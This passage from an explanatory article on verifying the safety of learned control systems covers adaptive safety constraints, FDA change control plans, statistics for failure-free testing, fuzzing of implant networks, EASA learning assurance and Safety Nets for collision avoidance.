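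The proof holds only if the model is accurate and the sensors locate the obstacle correctly. Lv and colleagues suggest treating the obstacle as larger than it is to allow for known errors.

### When conditions keep changing

A one-time repair is less useful on a road, where the safe distance to other cars changes with the traffic, so a car that perfectly retains its old safety rule may be following the wrong one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a forecast of traffic conditions to adjust the rule in advance. The program requires larger gaps when the forecast shows dense or aggressive traffic, and tightens the limits further if conditions are likely to change faster than the car can adapt. It also spreads the remaining cost budget over the remaining steps. With 10 units left for 100 steps, each step may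 use at most 0.1 units, or less if the forecast is risky.

In a simulated motorway merge with strong changes in traffic conditions, the adaptive rule averaged 1.55 violations and a fixed rule 4.76, compared with 165.1 for an unconstrained policy. The adaptive rule earned about 8 per cent less reward than the fixed one. The program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate them, and Tomashevskiy warns that a wrong estimate can produce the wrong rule.

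### Getting updates approved in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an approved device. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

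- A description of the planned modifications.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the update.
- An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.

For the glucose alarm, the plan could allow retraining on data from a new version of the sensor. The protocol could require a test on 2,000 new low-glucose episodes, with an upper bound on the miss rate below 5 per cent, and require the maker to keep the old network if the candidate fails. If the maker wants monthly updates, the protocol should also divide the permitted error probability among the updates. Extending an alarm for adults to children would probably need a new submission, because it changes who the device is for.

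Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose using certified regions as evidence for regulators. They cite the principles for such plans that the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published in 2023. The maker could use a certified region to show that no update will push the alarm's average accuracy for its original patients below a set level, but would still need test data from the new sensor to show that the updated alarm works with it.

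## Checking a claim that training was safe

A regulator, customer or insurer may receive a network with a short statement such as "trained with zero safety violations". The statement can be true and still leave out most of what matters. An assessor can ask five questions, in this order, because a count of violations means little until it is clear what counts as one:

1. **Which requirement did the network meet?** If it was a cost budget and not a ban, "zero violations" may only mean that the average cost never exceeded the budget.
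2. **When did the developer count violations?** The count may cover all of training or only the final network. It should include warm-up periods and the training of any filter or fallback policy. The zero violations that Oh and colleagues achieved with a filter, for example, don't cover the simulated steps that trained the filter itself.
3. **On which system?** It could be a simulator, one test robot or the machines that customers use. The assessor also needs to know whether a filter was running.
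4. **In how many runs?** Training again with different random numbers can give a different result. If five runs contain no violation, the share of runs that would contain one could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
5. **Which assumptions has nobody proved?** These may include a safe starting policy, an accurate simulator or a maximum size for disturbances. The developer should list them and give the evidence for each.

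### Two runs with the same final cost

Suppose two developers each train a delivery robot for 10,000 episodes, with a budget of 0.02 collisions per episode.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per episode, episodes 1 to 1,000 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Episodes 1,001 to 4,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Episodes 4,001 to 9,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Episodes 9,001 to 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total collisions | 110 | 7,510 |
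| Total above budget | 0 | 7,320 |

If the developers report only the last 1,000 episodes, the runs look identical. In a simulator the other 7,500 collisions harm nobody, but on a real pavement they would make run B unacceptable. The assessor should ask for the total number of collisions over all of training. Dividing that total by the number of steps gives a cost rate for comparing runs of different lengths fairly.

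Even the total doesn't show how the harm is spread across episodes. The ten collisions at the end of each run could have occurred in ten separate episodes or all in one. The share of episodes with a violation helps distinguish these cases. In Wagner and colleagues' Car Circle test, the PPO-Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 22, below the usual limit of 25, and 86 per cent of its episodes had no violation. The other 14 per cent must have had an average cost of about 157. A light touch and a crash also count the same, so the assessor should ask how severe the worst violations were.

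### What zero failures can show

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Equivalent for one insulin patient, at one episode per night |
|---|---|---|
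| 100 | 3% | 3 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 82 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million | 8,200 years |

The limit is the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out, so the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in 3,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent. If the developer then retrains the network, the count has to start again, because the old episodes tested a different network.

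The calculation does not fit training episodes neatly, because the policy changes as it learns. Each episode has its own failure probability, and a run without failures limits only the average of these probabilities. Suppose the policy carries no risk for 2,900 episodes, then learns a faster route that fails 1 per cent of the time. The next 100 episodes would still contain no failure in 37 per cent of such runs. In those runs, the developer would see 3,000 episodes without a failure, but the final policy's failure rate would be ten times the calculated limit of 0.1 per cent. To test the final network, the developer has to stop training, fix the parameters and run new episodes.

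The episodes also have to be independent. If 30 patients each use an insulin controller for 100 nights, the test covers 3,000 nights but only 30 patients. Suppose the controller is dangerous for one patient in 50. A random group of 30 would have a 55 per cent chance of including no such patient, and more nights with the same group would not change that.

Choosing a network from many candidates can also undermine the result. A network that fails in 0.1 per cent of episodes has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-episode test. If a developer tests 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The assessor should ask how many networks the developer tested, rather than look only at the results for the chosen one.

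A simulator can run three million episodes cheaply, but the result is a failure rate for the simulator, not for the real system.

### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely find rare failures, so an assessor can also search for them. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, did this for networks that convert camera images into electrical stimulation for people with visual implants. Too much charge or current can damage tissue. Their program repeats four steps:

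1. Pick an image and alter it, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening it.
2. Run the network and record any output that breaks a safety limit.
3. Measure whether the new output extends the range of behaviour tested so far.
4. If it does, keep the altered image as a starting point for further changes.

One limit is that each electrical pulse, which has two equal phases, must end before the next one starts. At 20 pulses per second, each pulse has 50 milliseconds, so two 30-millisecond phases would not fit. Other limits cover the charge at each electrode, the total current and the number of active electrodes.

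The search found various outputs that exceeded the limits in networks for the retina and the visual cortex. These networks had been trained for good perception, without explicit safety limits. The method doesn't need access to a network's internals, so an assessor can use it on a supplier's closed product.

An implant's firmware normally reduces or drops unsafe pulses. Downing and colleagues point out that this protects the patient but hides whether the network was safe. A developer should therefore report violations before and after these safeguards act. The number of failures found in a search is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to find bad cases. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these tests either.

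### What Safety Gymnasium measures

Many research papers support their safety claims with results from Safety Gymnasium. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Other tasks set a speed limit. The benchmark returns a reward and a separate cost at every step, and researchers usually report the average total of each per episode. The benchmark is useful for comparing algorithms because everyone can use the same robots, tasks and costs.

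The benchmark is less useful as evidence that a particular machine is safe. Many of the hazards are marked areas that the robot can drive through undamaged, and the episode normally continues after a violation. The usual target is an average cost, and Oh and colleagues note that this permits rare catastrophic failures. The standard tasks also use the same layout generator and physics for training and testing, so they don't show what happens when the brakes weaken or a sensor drifts. The final scores leave out violations during training unless researchers add them up separately.

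A good benchmark result is a reason to try an algorithm, but the developer still has to test the finished system under the conditions in which it will be used.

### How European aviation assesses a trained network

Aviation has one of the most detailed procedures for checking a claim that training was safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls it learning assurance and describes it in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems work with one as a team.

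Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. A neural network goes through two such descents, one to train it and one to turn it into software for the aircraft, so the process has the shape of a W. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, works through these steps:

1. **Requirements.** The applicant states what the network must do and defines its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions it has to handle, such as speeds, distances and weather. It also sets quality standards for the data.
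2. **Data management.** It collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into three sets, for training, for choosing between candidate networks and for the final test. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share any example with the others. To look for gaps, the applicant can divide the domain into small boxes and count the examples in each.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, it records the network's design, the loss, the training hardware and software, and the acceptable levels of error and robustness. It also calculates how much worse the network could perform on new data.
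4. **Training.** It keeps the training curves and gives evidence that the training process is reproducible.
5. **Learning process verification.** It runs the network on the test set, then on noisy inputs, rare cases, inputs from outside the domain and inputs chosen to cause errors.
6. **Implementation.** It converts the network for the aircraft's computer. If a change could alter the network's behaviour, such as removing some of its parameters to save memory, the applicant has to go back and verify the changed network.
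7. **Verification on the aircraft's hardware.** It repeats the tests there and checks that the conversion has preserved the network's properties.
8. **Verification of the verification.** It confirms that the tests covered every requirement, and every pair of operating conditions in the domain.

The applicant then tests the complete system in the conventional way. If the applicant changes the data or the settings in response to a poor result in step 5, it may need a new test set, because the old one has now influenced the network.

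The calculation in step 3 is difficult for neural networks. One classic result states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the error in training and the error in use is less than

√( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex the network's behaviour can be. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap could be up to 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. Alternatively, a bound can be calculated from separate test data, regardless of the network's complexity. With a million independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.12 points, but the applicant has to collect those examples in addition to the training data.

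This version of the procedure, Issue 02 (March 2024), excludes systems that continue to learn in use. It also doesn't count accidents during training, so an applicant that trained on a real aircraft would have to account for those separately. The three fixed data sets are a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because a policy's actions determine what data it receives.

A new version, Proposed Issue 03, appeared in June 2026, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, which can operate with little or no human intervention. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as a proposal. The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According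 to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, these specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow.

Researchers have also begun to fill this gap. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

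### Safety Nets: a network with a table of its errors

Developers can check every possible input to some systems. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. One, HCAS, advises pilots to turn, and the other, VCAS, advises them to climb or descend. Engineers want a network to replace most of the ACAS X table because the full table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

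A Safety Net takes four steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run them on every entry and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry that they get wrong, with the correct advice, in a smaller table.
4. In use, round the current situation to the nearest entry and look it up in the smaller table. If it is not there, use the network's advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
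|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the error table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per decision on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The combined system gives the table's advice for every entry, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger error table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives directly. The error at the checked points is the same in development and in use, so no statistical bound is necessary. They use the same data for training and testing, which would normally be a serious fault, but here the network only has to handle entries in that data. This is their interpretation of the objectives, not a ruling by EASA.

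The sizes show that the method works, but both Safety Nets take more memory than a plain list of advice would. At one byte per entry, such a list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Compression matters for the real systems, which are far larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion entries for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS, and warn that a production version would be considerably larger than theirs.

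An assessor would also have to check inputs that fall between table entries. HCAS has 41 values for each angle. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding to the nearest one can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or almost 800 feet to the side at a distance of 10,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between entries instead. An earlier Safety Net proved agreement across whole boxes of inputs, but only for one pair of speeds and one time to closest approach.

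The guarantee also depends on the table being right, because the Safety Net reproduces any bad advice in it. The check should run again on the aircraft's own computer, because different rounding there could change the network's answer for an entry it previously got right.

### Inputs that nobody can list

A Safety Net requires a finite list of inputs that is short enough to check, and a correct answer for each. Fox and colleagues' insulin controller has neither. It takes in 96 numbers, so even if each had only 10 possible values, there would be 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nobody has a table of the correct dose for each combination, since the best dose also depends on the patient's next meal and on exercise. Developers could still store the errors they find, but the same input would almost never come up again. The same is true of camera images.

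For these systems, the assessor has to combine partial evidence, such as failure-free tests of the final network, proofs for particular regions of inputs, and a filter that runs during use. EASA's procedure also requires the applicant to plan for monitoring, including how the system will detect inputs unlike its training data or outside its operational design domain, and what data it will record. Those records let an assessor check later whether the conditions of use still match the test conditions.
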